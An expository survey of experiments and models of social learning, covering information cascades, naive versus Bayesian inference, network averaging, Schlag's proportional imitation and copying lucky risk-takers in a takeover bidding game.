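Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had students at the University of Virginia play the urn game in groups of six, usually for 15 rounds. In the basic version, urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held the reverse, so the drawn ball matched the right urn two-thirds of the time. Students drew in private, announced their guesses in turn and earned money if they were right. A cascade could start only in rounds where the early guesses clearly favoured one urn, and one did start in about 70% of those rounds. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and observed substantial cascades.

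These results show that people will set aside their own evidence when nothing rewards them for agreeing with others, but not that they reason as the model describes. A student could have made almost all the same choices by adding up the guesses for each urn, including her own ball in the count, and choosing the urn with the larger total. After two guesses of A, a student with a *b* ball counts two against one and guesses A, just as a Bayesian does. She doesn't need to consider why the others guessed as they did. If she treats each guess as evidence only of that person's own ball, she is making an inference, but a naive one.

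A long row of identical guesses does not prove that anyone is in a cascade, because a person who agrees with the crowd might have disagreed given stronger evidence against it. To distinguish such agreement from a cascade, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, gave participants signals that varied continuously in strength and elicited their beliefs.

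Anderson and Holt also ran sessions in which Bayes' rule and a simple count could disagree. In these sessions, urn A held six *a* balls and one *b*, and urn B held five *a* balls and two *b*. A *b* ball doubles the odds on urn B, while an *a* ball multiplies the odds on urn A by only 6/5. Two *a* balls and one *b* therefore favour urn B by 2 to 1.44, although a simple count favours A. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, picked out the 79 decisions in which Bayes' rule and the count disagreed. Students followed Bayes' rule in 39 of them, about as often as they would have by chance, and followed their own ball in 52.

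Students in these sessions may not have used Bayes' rule even when their decisions fit it. A student could have reached the Bayesian answer every time, with far less work, by checking whether the share of *b* balls was closer to one-seventh or to two-sevenths.

In a long cascade, a Bayesian learns nothing from the tenth guess beyond what the first two showed, whereas someone who counts guesses becomes more confident with each one. In *Behavioral Social Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2009) list regularities from many of these experiments, including that participants become more confident as a cascade grows. Long cascades are also much more robust than the theory predicts, continuing even when participants hold accurate evidence against them. Short cascades are more fragile than predicted, because participants with weak contrary evidence often break them. Counting can explain why long cascades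 are so robust, but the breaking of short ones looks more like too much trust in one's own evidence, which analyses that pool many cascade experiments also find.

Huck and Oechssler tested the reasoning directly by putting cascade problems into a university exam. The 63 students had just taken a microeconomics course that covered Bayes' rule, and the correct choice was worth about 5% of the final grade. The question stated that everyone before them had chosen rationally, so they did not have to guess how competent the others were. One problem put 21 of them in the position of Banerjee's second diner. Their signal cancelled the first person's, which left a prior of 51% in favour of the option that person had chosen, so Bayes' rule required them to follow. Only six did, and the other 15 went with their own signal, which would have stopped Banerjee's herd at the second diner.

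The exam was a single attempt, so it doesn't show whether people do better with practice. When Huck and Oechssler went back to nine of Anderson and Holt's sessions, they found no significant improvement between the first two rounds, with 84 Bayesian choices out of 108, and the last two, with 89 out of 108.

In another exam problem, four people had already chosen B, and the student had a signal for A that was slightly more accurate than each of theirs. The Bayesian answer is A, because the second, third and fourth people were only following the first. A student could also reach A just by trusting her own signal, whereas following the majority would lead her to B. Sixteen of the 21 students who had this problem chose A, but only three could give the correct argument for it.

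## Telling inference from simple rules for following others

In the urn game, Bayes' rule and a simple count of guesses usually favour the same urn. To tell which one people use, researchers have built tasks in which participants can see that several earlier choices were based on the same evidence. Someone who takes this into account will choose very differently from someone who treats each choice as separate evidence.

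### Two rules that ignore where opinions come from

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin formalized one such mistake in 2010. A person who makes naive inferences treats each choice she sees as if it reflected only the chooser's private signal, though it also reflects earlier choices. She uses Bayes' rule, but with a false belief about how others decide. In the game with 60% signals, after ten guesses of urn A in a row, a Bayesian puts the odds on A at 12 to 7. Someone who makes naive inferences multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each guess and arrives at 58 to 1.

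Eyster and Rabin proved that people who reason this way can become almost certain of the wrong answer, even when each choice reveals exactly what the chooser believes. In *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in one of their proofs and filled it without changing the conclusion.

The other rule comes from a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each period, everyone replaces her opinion with the average of her own and her neighbours' opinions from the period before. Suppose three farmers live along a road and talk only to the people next door. They expect the new seed to yield 6, 12 and 6 sacks, an average of 8. After one round of averaging, their estimates are 9, 8 and 9, and after many rounds all three settle at about 8.6. The middle farmer's first estimate ends up with three-sevenths of the weight instead of a third, because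 both of the others hear it and she then hears it back from them.

Averaging and naive inference both count some evidence more than once, but only naive inference can push an opinion outside the range of opinions people started with. It adds evidence up, so the same few signals can produce more and more extreme beliefs.

### Why a rational observer subtracts

Bayesian and naive inference differ most sharply when several people act at once. Suppose *n* people act in each period, everyone sees all actions from earlier periods, and each action reveals the sum of the evidence held by the person who takes it. Let S1 and S2 be the total private evidence of the people who act in the first and second periods, and let A1 and A2 be the totals of their actions.

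First-period actions reveal only private evidence, so A1 = S1. Each person in the second period adds S1 to her own signal. There are *n* of them, so their actions contain S1 *n* times over:

A2 = S2 + n × S1

An observer in the third period wants S1 + S2, with each signal counted once. She gets it by adding up the second-period actions and taking away the surplus copies:

S1 + S2 = A2 − (n − 1) × A1

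With four people in each period, someone choosing in the third period should give the first movers' actions a weight of minus 3. If each of the first four people has evidence worth +5 and each of the next four has evidence worth 0, the first-period actions are 5 each, for a total of 20, and the second-period actions are 20 each, for a total of 80. The evidence adds up to 20, which is 80 − 3 × 20. Someone who makes naive inferences adds all eight actions and gets 100.

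Favourable early opinions can count against an option. If the first reports on a company's shares were glowing, the next analysts will have read them, and their reports should be glowing too. If the later reports are merely good, what those analysts found out for themselves must have been bad.

When people act one at a time, *n* is 1 and the weight on earlier movers is zero. A rational person adds her own evidence to the last action, which someone might also do without thinking about the others at all. Most cascade experiments have people act one at a time, so they cannot show whether anyone subtracts earlier actions. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, show that this arrangement is unusual, because in most other natural ones a rational person has to give negative weight to some of the actions she observes.

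### Whether people subtract

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, turned this derivation into a task that needs only addition and subtraction. Each of 168 students at University College London saw the result of 100 simulated coin flips, and her private signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails. She then entered her estimate of the sum of her own signal and all signals from earlier periods. She could see everyone's earlier entries but not their signals. She earned £24 minus 25p for each unit of error.

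In half the sessions, the students moved one at a time. About three-quarters of entries exactly equalled the last entry plus the student's own signal, which is the rational choice if everyone else does the same. Students earned £18.25 on average; they would have earned £16.99 if they had used only their own signals.

In the other sessions, four students moved in each period, and they first needed to subtract in the third. Of the 84 entries in that period, 29 (35%) fitted correct subtraction, with a weight of −3, and 18 (21%) fitted naive inference. The sums get harder in later periods. In the last period, the correct weights are 1, −3, 9, −27 and 81, from the latest entries to the earliest. Over the third to sixth periods, 16% of entries fitted correct subtraction, 23% fitted naive inference, and most fitted neither.

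On average, students in the third period gave the first movers a weight of 0.09. The standard error is about 1, so the estimate is consistent with the weight of 1 that naive inference predicts, but not with the −3 that rational inference predicts. The failure to subtract also appears in how much the first four signals affected later entries. A rational student counts each of those signals once, however late she moves.

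| Period | Weight if everyone is rational | Weight if everyone makes naive inferences | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 125 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 625 | 19.6 |

Students therefore overcounted early evidence badly, but far less than pure naive inference implies. Some noticed that the numbers had become absurd and entered much smaller ones.

One game shows how the errors spread. The first four signals added up to −18 and the second-period entries to −72. In the third period, a student with a signal of 6 subtracted correctly and entered −12. Two others, with signals of −8 and −6, added both totals to their own signals and entered −98 and −96. By the sixth period, three of the four entries were below −1,600, though none of the targets was below −30. The worst entry, −2,046 against a target of −2, came from a student who had applied all five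 weights perfectly. The weights are correct only if everyone else applies them too, and large weights magnify other people's mistakes.

So a late mover who did not subtract could still have been rational, because she might have doubted, correctly, that the others were subtracting. Eyster and colleagues calculate that students in these sessions would have earned the most by discounting what they inferred from others by 98%. The third period is a fairer test, because 81 of the 84 first-period entries and 67 of the 84 second-period entries were what a rational student would enter. In that period, almost two-thirds of students still did not subtract correctly.

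Because of this, students who moved four at a time earned £14.93 on average, when they could have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals and ignoring everyone else. In the last three periods they earned £8.90 instead of £16.60. Eyster and colleagues believe theirs is the first experiment in which the chance to learn from others left people worse off on average. Practice might reduce these losses. The students did not learn their targets until the end, but by their third and last game correct subtraction had become more common than naive inference.

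### Neighbours who talk to each other

In everyday life, people usually hear from the same few neighbours repeatedly, and learn what those neighbours would choose but not how sure they are. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) studied this case with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. People worked in groups of seven, and each had a map showing who could see whose guesses. They had to guess the main colour of a bag that held five balls of one colour and two of another. Each person saw one ball at the start, which had a five-in-seven chance of matching the main colour, and saw no more balls after that. They guessed, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. In India, a correct guess in a randomly chosen round paid 100 rupees, which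 with the fee for taking part came to just under a day's wage.

When people can announce only a colour, DeGroot's averaging becomes a majority vote. Each person counts her own last guess and her neighbours', and follows the majority. If there is a tie, she keeps her guess.

People who vote this way can get stuck. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group a clan if each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Suppose three friends see each other's guesses, and each also sees the guesses of at most two outsiders. If all three guess yellow, each counts three yellow guesses, including her own, against at most two blue ones. None of them will ever change her guess, even if everyone else in the network has good reason to guess blue. Bayesians would not get stuck like this, because they would work out that a friend who repeats her guess may have learned nothing new, while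 an outsider who changes hers has learned something.

Restricting people to announcing a single colour matters because it hides small changes of opinion from their neighbours. If people could announce exact probabilities, repeated averaging would bring nearly everyone in a large network to the right answer, provided nobody had too many links. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority voting on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of households got stuck on the wrong answer.

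They chose the experimental networks so that Bayesians and majority voters would often guess differently, and then counted what people did in those cases:

| Behaviour | If everyone is Bayesian | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong guess that Bayesians would have left | 0% | 95% | 30% |
| A person already able to work out which colour most signals favoured switches with her neighbours | 0% | 95% | 60% |
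| A person reacts to a neighbour who cannot know anything new to her | 0% | 93% | 61% |
| A person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees and more | 0% | 83% | 55% |

In the last row, a Bayesian would copy her better-informed neighbour's last guess and ignore everyone else. Most villagers did not, so they copied the wrong people as well as copying too much. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) later showed that outright copying is the best policy in fewer cases than the original theorem said. Someone who copies a neighbour uses that neighbour's information one round late, so copying is safe only if the neighbour also knows everything the copier's other neighbours know. The correction affects one position in one of the three networks and does not change the experimental results.

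Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated the share of each type, assuming that everyone either voted with the majority or was a Bayesian who knew that some of the others were not. The mix that made the recorded guesses most likely had 10% Bayesians among the villagers and 50% among the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. These figures depend on there being only two types, since a villager who did something else still had to be counted as one of them. The estimate for villagers therefore means that majority voting fits most of their guesses better than Bayesian inference does, not that 90% of them consciously counted votes. The difference between the samples may reflect education, as Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

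The Bayesians in this model do not allow for other people's mistakes, although about 13% of guesses were mistakes under either rule. Allowing for them would be more realistic but impractical to compute. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that if a computer needed one second to work out Bayesian guesses without mistakes, it would need about 377 million years with them. People could guess as if they had done these calculations without actually doing them, like Friedman's billiard player, but the villagers' guesses did not match even the version that ignores mistakes.

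Grimm and Mengel (2018), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, give a reason to doubt that people simply average their neighbours' guesses. Participants saw one private signal and then guessed repeatedly while watching their neighbours. Grimm and Mengel varied how much participants knew about the shape of the network, and this changed how often they guessed correctly. It should have made no difference to people who average, because they use only their neighbours' guesses. Averaging still fitted more individual decisions than Bayesian inference did, but each model correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the beliefs that groups came to agree on. When Grimm and Mengel tested more models, they found that people do give less weight to neighbours whose information overlaps, but more crudely than a Bayesian would.

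Bayesian models can also outperform simple rules. *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"* describes three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths (2024), in which people revised their beliefs after seeing a summary of many others' opinions. Simpler rules fitted a substantial share of participants better, but a Bayesian model predicted the revisions best overall, perhaps partly because a summary doesn't show who listened to whom.

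### Copying that adds no evidence and still helps

In all the network and coin-flip tasks, other people's choices were worth watching because they reflected evidence that a participant could not see directly. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) removed that reason by showing everyone all the evidence.

Their 606 participants, students at two American universities, played ten games of 20 rounds each, in groups of eight in the main versions. As in the earlier urn game, a ball matched the urn's main colour 60% of the time, but here the colours were red and green. In every round, everyone guessed and then drew a new ball. Participants were paid for one randomly chosen round, $20 if their guess was correct and $5 if it was wrong. In one version, 82 participants saw every ball drawn in their group. In another, 152 saw all the balls and everyone's past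 guesses. A table on the screen showed the full record, so nobody had to remember it.

A Bayesian in this game counts the balls and guesses whichever colour has come up more often. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, once she can see the signals, she learns nothing more from the actions that people based on them. She should therefore do equally well in both versions, guessing correctly 71% of the time in the second round and 99% in the last.

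The usual account of harmful herding does not predict an improvement either. In a cascade, copying is harmful because it hides private evidence, but here the balls stay in view whatever people guess. If people treated the guesses as extra evidence, they would count the same balls twice and might follow each other into error. Having twice as many items to look at could also confuse them.

Yet participants who saw the others' guesses were correct about five percentage points more often, and they agreed with each other more. The advantage was clear when the evidence was close, which Agranov and colleagues define as a difference of at most 14 between the numbers of red and green balls. In those cases, participants who saw only the balls chose the colour that was ahead 73% of the time, and those who also saw guesses chose it 79% of the time. When one colour was far ahead, participants largely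 ignored the others' guesses.

The five-point difference is fairly weak evidence on its own, because its standard error is 2.8 points and it is significant only at the 10% level. Participants saw only the balls in just three sessions, all online, whereas half of the sessions with guesses took place in a laboratory. The setting is unlikely to explain the difference, because Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between the online and laboratory sessions with guesses. The stronger evidence that participants used each other's guesses is that their choices followed those guesses even when the count of balls was the same.

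The guesses helped because people make mistakes when counting. A full record of the balls shows which colour is ahead, but a participant who glances at a long table may get it wrong, particularly when the count is close. The guesses add no information about the urn beyond what the balls reveal, but they can help the participant work out which colour is ahead, because the others don't all make the same mistakes. If each of seven people picks the leading colour 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 93% of the time. Real participants' mistakes were not independent once they had begun to copy each other, so the true benefit is smaller.

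This result rules out a Bayesian who never miscounts, but not a person who knows that she miscounts and sensibly consults the others. She would also rely on others most when the count is close. She is like the person in Lipman's example who is unsure of a fact that follows from arithmetic.

Agranov and colleagues propose a simpler account, in which people respond to the balls and to others' guesses with some randomness and don't optimise anything. In each round, the participant looks at the last guess of one other person, picked at random. Call it G, which is +1 for red and −1 for green. She also forms an impression, E, of the evidence:

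E = (red balls − green balls) / (total balls)^ψ

P(she guesses red) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βE + γG))

Here β is the weight on the balls and γ is the weight on the other person's guess. The exponent ψ determines how much less a given lead counts for a participant as the total grows. A Bayesian considers only the lead, so her ψ is 0. Someone who looks at the proportion of red balls has a ψ of 1. For participants who saw both balls and guesses, the best-fitting values were 1.27 for β, 0.65 for γ and 0.63 for ψ.

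Suppose the group has drawn 45 red balls and 35 green ones. With these values, a participant guesses red 81% of the time if the person she looks at guessed red, and 54% of the time if that person guessed green. If seven in ten of the others guessed red, her chance of guessing red is 0.7 × 81% + 0.3 × 54%, or about 73%. If she gave their guesses no weight, it would be 69%. With 55 red balls and 25 green, the other person's guess matters much less. She guesses red 96% of the time if that person guessed red, and 86% of the time if that person guessed green. The model therefore produces heavy copying when the numbers of red and green balls are close and little copying otherwise, even though γ stays the same.

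Good and bad reasoners copied to a similar degree. Agranov and colleagues gave everyone six reasoning puzzles and estimated the weights separately for high and low scorers. High scorers gave much more weight to the balls than low scorers did (1.64 against 0.99), but only slightly more to others' guesses (0.68 against 0.61). Low scorers whose response to others' guesses in close cases was above their group's median were right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for other low scorers. Among high scorers, the figures were 91% and 81%. Some of these gaps may exist because attentive people both count well and look at what others do.

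In further versions of the game, participants saw only their own balls, so others' guesses did provide evidence they couldn't see directly. Seeing those guesses raised the share of correct answers by about eight percentage points, and seeing everyone's balls instead raised it by about eight more. Larger groups helped only when everyone could see all the balls; when participants saw others' guesses but not their balls, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. The same model, with somewhat different weights, also reproduces these results.

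Participants departed from Bayesian inference in both experiments, but copying helped in this one and did great harm when students added up coin flips. In the coin-flip task, students could not see the earlier signals, so they could not check an inflated entry, and whoever added it to the others inflated the total further. In the urn task, anyone could go back to the balls, and no guess could be more extreme than red or green. Copying also helped only because people kept counting the balls. Participants made their first guesses before seeing any balls, so if everyone had only copied after that, those first guesses would have determined all the later ones.

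## Copying by results when outcomes are partly luck

In the urn and coin-flip tasks, participants could see what others had guessed but not whether the guesses were right. A farmer who can see her neighbours' harvests has better evidence, because a harvest reflects how well a seed grew, not just what a neighbour believed about it. But it also reflects luck, so one unusually good harvest can mislead a farmer who copies the best result. The economist Karl Schlag worked out how someone should respond to such results if she sees only a few and cannot tell how much was luck.

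### A rule that is safe in every environment

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) imagines a population of people who choose from the same set of actions in each round. An action's payoff varies by chance, independently for each person, but always lies between a known minimum and maximum. After each round, everyone sees the action and payoff of one other person, and any person A is as likely to see B as B is to see A. Each person then chooses again, using only her own last action and payoff and the ones she has just seen, because she has forgotten everything before that.

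Someone who faces many problems of this kind and cannot tell them apart in advance needs one rule for all of them. Schlag calls a rule improving if it never lowers the expected payoff from one round to the next, whichever actions are good and however many people use each. He gives two reasons for this standard. First, a newcomer who takes over the place and last action of a random member of the population would want her next action to be no worse on average than the one she took over. Second, if everyone used the same rule, they would want their expected average payoff never to fall. Schlag shows that exactly the same rules meet both requirements.

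Someone who never switches meets the standard trivially, so the difficulty is finding a rule that also improves results. An obvious candidate is "imitate if better", which means switching whenever the other person earned more. This is the same as "imitate the best" when only one other person is observed.

Suppose a safe action always pays 30, while a risky one pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 40. People switch to the action of anyone they see earning more than they did. When a user of each action sees the other, the risky action's user switches with probability 0.6 and the safe action's user with probability 0.4. The risky action therefore tends to lose more users than it gains, even though it pays more on average. In a large population that starts evenly split and where people see each other at random, the share using the risky action falls to 45% after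 one round and to 11% after ten.

The trouble is that these people respond to how often one action beats the other and ignore by how much. Schlag's main theorem describes every rule that avoids this mistake. Take two people who used different actions and saw each other, and suppose the first earned x and the second earned y. Net switching towards the second person's action is the probability that the first person adopts it, minus the probability that the second person adopts the first one's action. A rule is improving if and only if it meets two conditions:

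1. People switch only to an action they have just seen.
2. Net switching equals σ × (y − x), where σ does not depend on the payoffs and lies between 0 and 1/(maximum − minimum).

The first condition follows from a worst case. Suppose a rule sometimes led a person to try an action that neither she nor the other person had used. The rule would lower her expected payoff in environments where their two actions are equally good and every other action always pays the minimum. This holds even if both of them have just earned the minimum, because they may have been unlucky, whereas the untried action might pay the minimum every time.

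The second condition is less intuitive, but a small change to the example shows where it comes from. If the safe payoff rises to 40, both actions have the same average payoff, and net switching between them, averaged over luck, must be zero. If people moved towards the risky action on balance, they would still do so after a slight cut in its chance of winning made it worse than the safe one. The same argument rules out a net movement towards the safe action. Since the risky action wins 40% of the time and loses 60% of the time, net switching towards it after a win must be 1.5 times as large as net switching away from it after a loss for the two to cancel. This matches the ratio of the payoff differences, since the winner is ahead by 60 and the loser is behind by 40. Schlag repeats this argument for every set of payoffs and shows that net switching must be a straight-line function of the payoff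 difference.

### Why proportional imitation is the best such rule

When net switching is linear in the difference between two people's payoffs, luck averages out. The expected payoff difference equals the difference between the two actions' means, so net movement towards the better action occurs at a rate of σ times that difference. Each net move also gains the difference in means, so the expected gain is σ × (difference in means)². A larger σ is therefore better in every environment, but σ is limited because the probability of switching cannot exceed 1, even when one person has earned the maximum and the other the minimum.

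Several rules reach this limit. In proportional imitation, a person never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with probability

(other's payoff − own payoff) / (maximum − minimum)

Another rule, which Schlag calls proportional reviewing, takes no account of what the other person earned. A person copies whoever she sees with a probability equal to her own shortfall from the maximum, divided by the same range. In the original example, where the safe action pays 30, the three rules give these chances of switching when users of the two actions see each other:

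| Rule | Leaves the risky action | Leaves the safe action | Net movement to the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate if better | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Proportional imitation | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | +0.10 |
| Proportional reviewing | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

The last two rules are equally good on average, but people who use proportional reviewing switch much more often and sometimes copy a result worse than their own. Schlag proves that among the rules that reach the limit, proportional imitation is the only one in which people never copy a lower payoff. It also involves the least switching and makes the population's average payoff vary least by chance, so he treats it as the best rule for someone with so little information.

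With proportional imitation, the share using the risky action instead rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and 73% after ten.

### From copying to the replicator dynamic

The same reasoning shows how a whole population changes. Suppose a share p₁ of people use action 1, a share p₂ use action 2, and so on, and that the actions' mean payoffs are m₁, m₂ and so on. In a large population where people see each other at random, a user of action 1 sees a user of action 2 in a fraction p₁ × p₂ of cases. Under proportional imitation, action 1 therefore gains from action 2, on balance,

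p₁ × p₂ × (m₁ − m₂) / (maximum − minimum)

Adding up the gains from all the other actions gives

new p₁ = p₁ + p₁ × (m₁ − population average) / (maximum − minimum)

This is a version of the replicator dynamic, which biologists use to model types of organism that reproduce according to their fitness. An action's share of the population grows if its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below, in proportion to the gap. In the example, the average starts at 35, so the risky action gains 0.5 × (40 − 35)/100, or 2.5 percentage points, in the first round.

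Schlag's result gives one precise set of conditions under which Alchian's comparison of copying with natural selection holds. A large population of forgetful copiers will, with near certainty, mostly end up using the best action that anyone was using at the start, as if they had calculated it. If the same people instead imitated anyone who did better, they would end up at the safe action, and an economist who assumed that they maximised their average payoff would predict the wrong choice. The as-if defence of rational choice theory therefore depends partly on which copying rule people follow. Under either rule, they would never discover an action that nobody was using.

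### What the guarantee costs

Proportional imitation is slow. If one action always paid 30 and another always paid 40, a person who imitated anyone better off would switch the first time she saw the better action. Under proportional imitation, she would switch only one time in ten. If payoffs could go as high as 1,000, she would switch only one time in a hundred, even though neither action ever paid more than 40. If payoffs had no upper limit, no improving rule could make any progress.

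Whether to accept slower learning in return for a rule that works everywhere depends on what a person knows about her environment. Schlag shows that imitate if better does no harm when luck has the same distribution around every action's mean, for example if the weather changes a farmer's harvest by the same number of sacks whichever seed she sows. It would be the best rule if people could see each other's expected payoffs instead of what they happened to earn. It goes wrong when one action rarely earns more than another but earns much more when it does. A Bayesian who thought such cases were rare might reasonably accept losses in them in return for faster progress in the rest. Schlag doesn't allow this because he requires a rule to work in every environment, which makes sense for someone with no idea which one she is in. He regards his rule as a benchmark for people with more memory or information,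 who might use it while they are still learning.

The requirement that people see each other equally often also matters. Suppose everyone watches one famous farmer, who uses the safe action. Under proportional imitation, 18% of those using the risky action switch to the safe one each round, and nobody but the famous farmer can switch to the risky one. The risky action disappears, even though it is better, because the farmer everyone watches happened not to use it.

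The theorem's first condition describes real behaviour less well than its second. Schlag mentions an experiment by M. Malawski in which over 30% of participants switched to actions they had not just observed, which a pure imitator would never do. A later informal look at the data showed that the gap between their own payoff and the other person's influenced whether they switched, and market experiments have since found more switching when the gap is larger.

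### Seeing more than one result

A person who can observe two others might copy whoever of the three (including herself) earned the most, or choose the action with the highest average payoff among the three. Schlag's *Which one should I imitate?* (1996) shows that neither rule is improving. Suppose the risky action pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, an average of 30, and the safe action always pays 20. In a large population split evenly between the two actions, 42% of risky-action users switch each round under either rule, compared with only 28% of safe-action users.

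With more observations, people who copy the best result make the opposite mistake. Suppose the risky action pays 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so that it averages 10, and the safe action pays 30. Someone who sees one user of the risky action has a 10% chance of seeing a win, while someone who sees 20 users has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. If she sees a win and copies it, she takes an action that pays a third as much on average as the safe one. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March with the same logic. As the number of competing firms grows, the top firm becomes more likely to be the one whose results vary the most, whatever its average.

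Schlag's own rule for two observations, which he calls adjusted proportional imitation, makes use of both results. If payoffs lie between 0 and 100, a person who earned x and saw others earn y and z copies the one who earned y, provided that y is more than x, with probability

½ × (y − x)/100 × (1 + (100 − z)/100)

Suppose she earned 30 and saw payoffs of 80 and 50. She copies the person who earned 80 with probability ½ × 0.5 × 1.5, or 37.5%, and the person who earned 50 with probability ½ × 0.2 × 1.2, or 12%. About half the time she keeps her current choice. The last factor in each product makes her more likely to copy a good result when the other result is poor. If one of the two had earned less than she did, she would never copy that person, but the low payoff would still make her more likely to copy the other.

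Unlike with one observation, no rule for two observations is best in every environment. But some rules always do at least as well as the best rule for one observation, and Schlag proves that no other rule in this group ever outperforms adjusted proportional imitation. If everyone uses it, better actions spread faster than under the best rule for one observation, especially when the average payoff is low. With an average payoff of 35, they spread 1.65 times as fast.

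In the published version, *Which One Should I Imitate?* (1999), Schlag looks for rules that lead a very large population to the best action in the long run. Under the optimal rules, people are more likely to copy the more successful of the two, but they must sometimes copy the second most successful. They also do best to sometimes keep their current action even when somebody else did better. "Copy the best" is not optimal because people who follow it never do either.

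### Popularity as a record of past seasons

In Schlag's model, chance affects each person's results independently, but farmers' results often vary together, since a dry spring may favour one seed throughout a valley. Even the average harvest from each seed across the whole valley is then a poor guide to which seed is usually better, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of weather that every farm shared.

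The economists Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg studied whether people who ignore past results can cope with luck in outcomes by also favouring the more widely used technology. Their paper *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (1993) found that such naive rules can sometimes lead to fairly efficient decisions in the long run, although people may be slow to adopt a better technology when it is new.

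Suppose the new seed yields 2 sacks more than the old one on average, but the weather changes this lead by anything from −10 to +10 sacks, with every value equally likely. Each spring a few farmers reconsider which seed to plant, knowing only how each did last year. If they choose the seed that did better, they choose the new one after 60% of years, so its share will fluctuate around 60% and never settle.

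Now suppose that they demand a bigger lead from a less popular seed. They choose the new one only if its lead last year was more than 10 × (1 − 2s) sacks, where s is the share of farmers who already grow it. If that share is 60%, they choose the new seed even when it yielded up to 2 sacks less than the old one, so the chance that they choose it is 70%. In general, this chance is 10 percentage points above the seed's current share, up to 100%. The new seed therefore tends to spread until everyone grows it. But when only 5% of farmers grow it, those who reconsider choose it only 15% of the time, compared with 60% if they ignored popularity.

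Popularity helps here because today's share reflects farmers' choices after many different seasons. Someone who has forgotten those seasons can use the share as a rough record of them. But the right weight for popularity depends on how much the weather matters, which a forgetful farmer may not know. If the farmers used 20 instead of 10 in the formula, a new seed with a share below 40% would tend to become less common, and they could keep planting the worse seed indefinitely.

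Farmers who hear about only a few other farms can also give weight to popularity without meaning to. Ellison and Fudenberg (1995), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, found that people are more likely to end up all making the same choice when they communicate less. They may all settle on the action that is better on average, which tends to happen when each person hears from only a few others.

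Hearing more reports can make a farmer less likely to choose the better seed, even though it gives her more information. Suppose that a farmer who reconsiders her seed asks two others what they grew. If both grew the same seed, she sows that one, and if they grew different seeds, she picks whichever did better last year. The weather affects all farms alike, and the new seed again does better in 60% of years. When 90% of farmers grow it, there is an 81% chance that both of her contacts do and an 18% chance that only one does. She therefore chooses it with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.6, or about 92%, so its share tends to rise. If she asks ten others instead, she will usually hear about both seeds and pick the one that did better last year. She then chooses the new seed only 74% of the time, so its share tends to fall.

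The farmer with two contacts does well only because the better seed outperforms the other in most years. If she were choosing between the lottery that averages 40 and the certain 30, the lottery would return less than 30 most of the time, and asking fewer people would help the certain 30 take over, even though it is worse on average.

### Copying lucky risk-takers

In these models, people see a neighbour's result by chance, but in real life they often choose whom to look at and tend to pick whoever did best. Theo Offerman and Andrew Schotter tested the consequences of this in *Imitation and luck* (2007). Participants had to make a risky decision whose outcome depended partly on their own luck. Before deciding, they could look up people who had already faced the same problem, whom the experimenters had ranked by success.

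In the first experiment, participants mostly looked up and copied lucky risk seekers. They could have found information that would have helped them solve the problem rationally by looking up other predecessors, so their mistake was partly in whom they looked up. This mistake is easy to make when predecessors are ranked by success. If some took large risks and others small ones, those who took large risks will be at the top if they were lucky and at the bottom if they were unlucky.

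Offerman and Schotter used a takeover game for the second experiment. A buyer bids for a firm without knowing its value to the owner, who accepts if the bid is at least that value. In a typical version, the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the firm is worth 50% more to the buyer. Suppose she bids 60. If the owner accepts, the firm is worth between 0 and 60 to him, or 30 on average, and so 45 on average to her. She pays 60, so she loses 15 on average when she gets the firm. Every positive bid loses money on average for the same reason, so she should bid nothing. People who overlook this and bid too much suffer the winner's curse.

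Someone who bids 100 loses 25 on average, but if the firm is worth 100 to its owner, she gains 50, which is more than any lower bid could earn. The top of a long ranking will therefore consist of people who bid high and were lucky. A newcomer who copies them will raise an already bad bid and lose more on average.

Changing the range of values reverses the effect. If the firm is always worth between 50 and 100 to its owner, the best bid is 100, which gains 12.5 on average. A buyer who doesn't realise that a higher bid gets her a better firm on average would bid only about 81, an error called the loser's curse. High bidders again fill the top of the ranking, but copying them now raises her bid towards 100.

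The experiment produced that pattern. Participants tended to copy successful predecessors in both versions, which made the winner's curse worse and the loser's curse milder. This is good evidence of copying, because participants who had learned from their predecessors how the game works would have moved towards the best bid in both versions.

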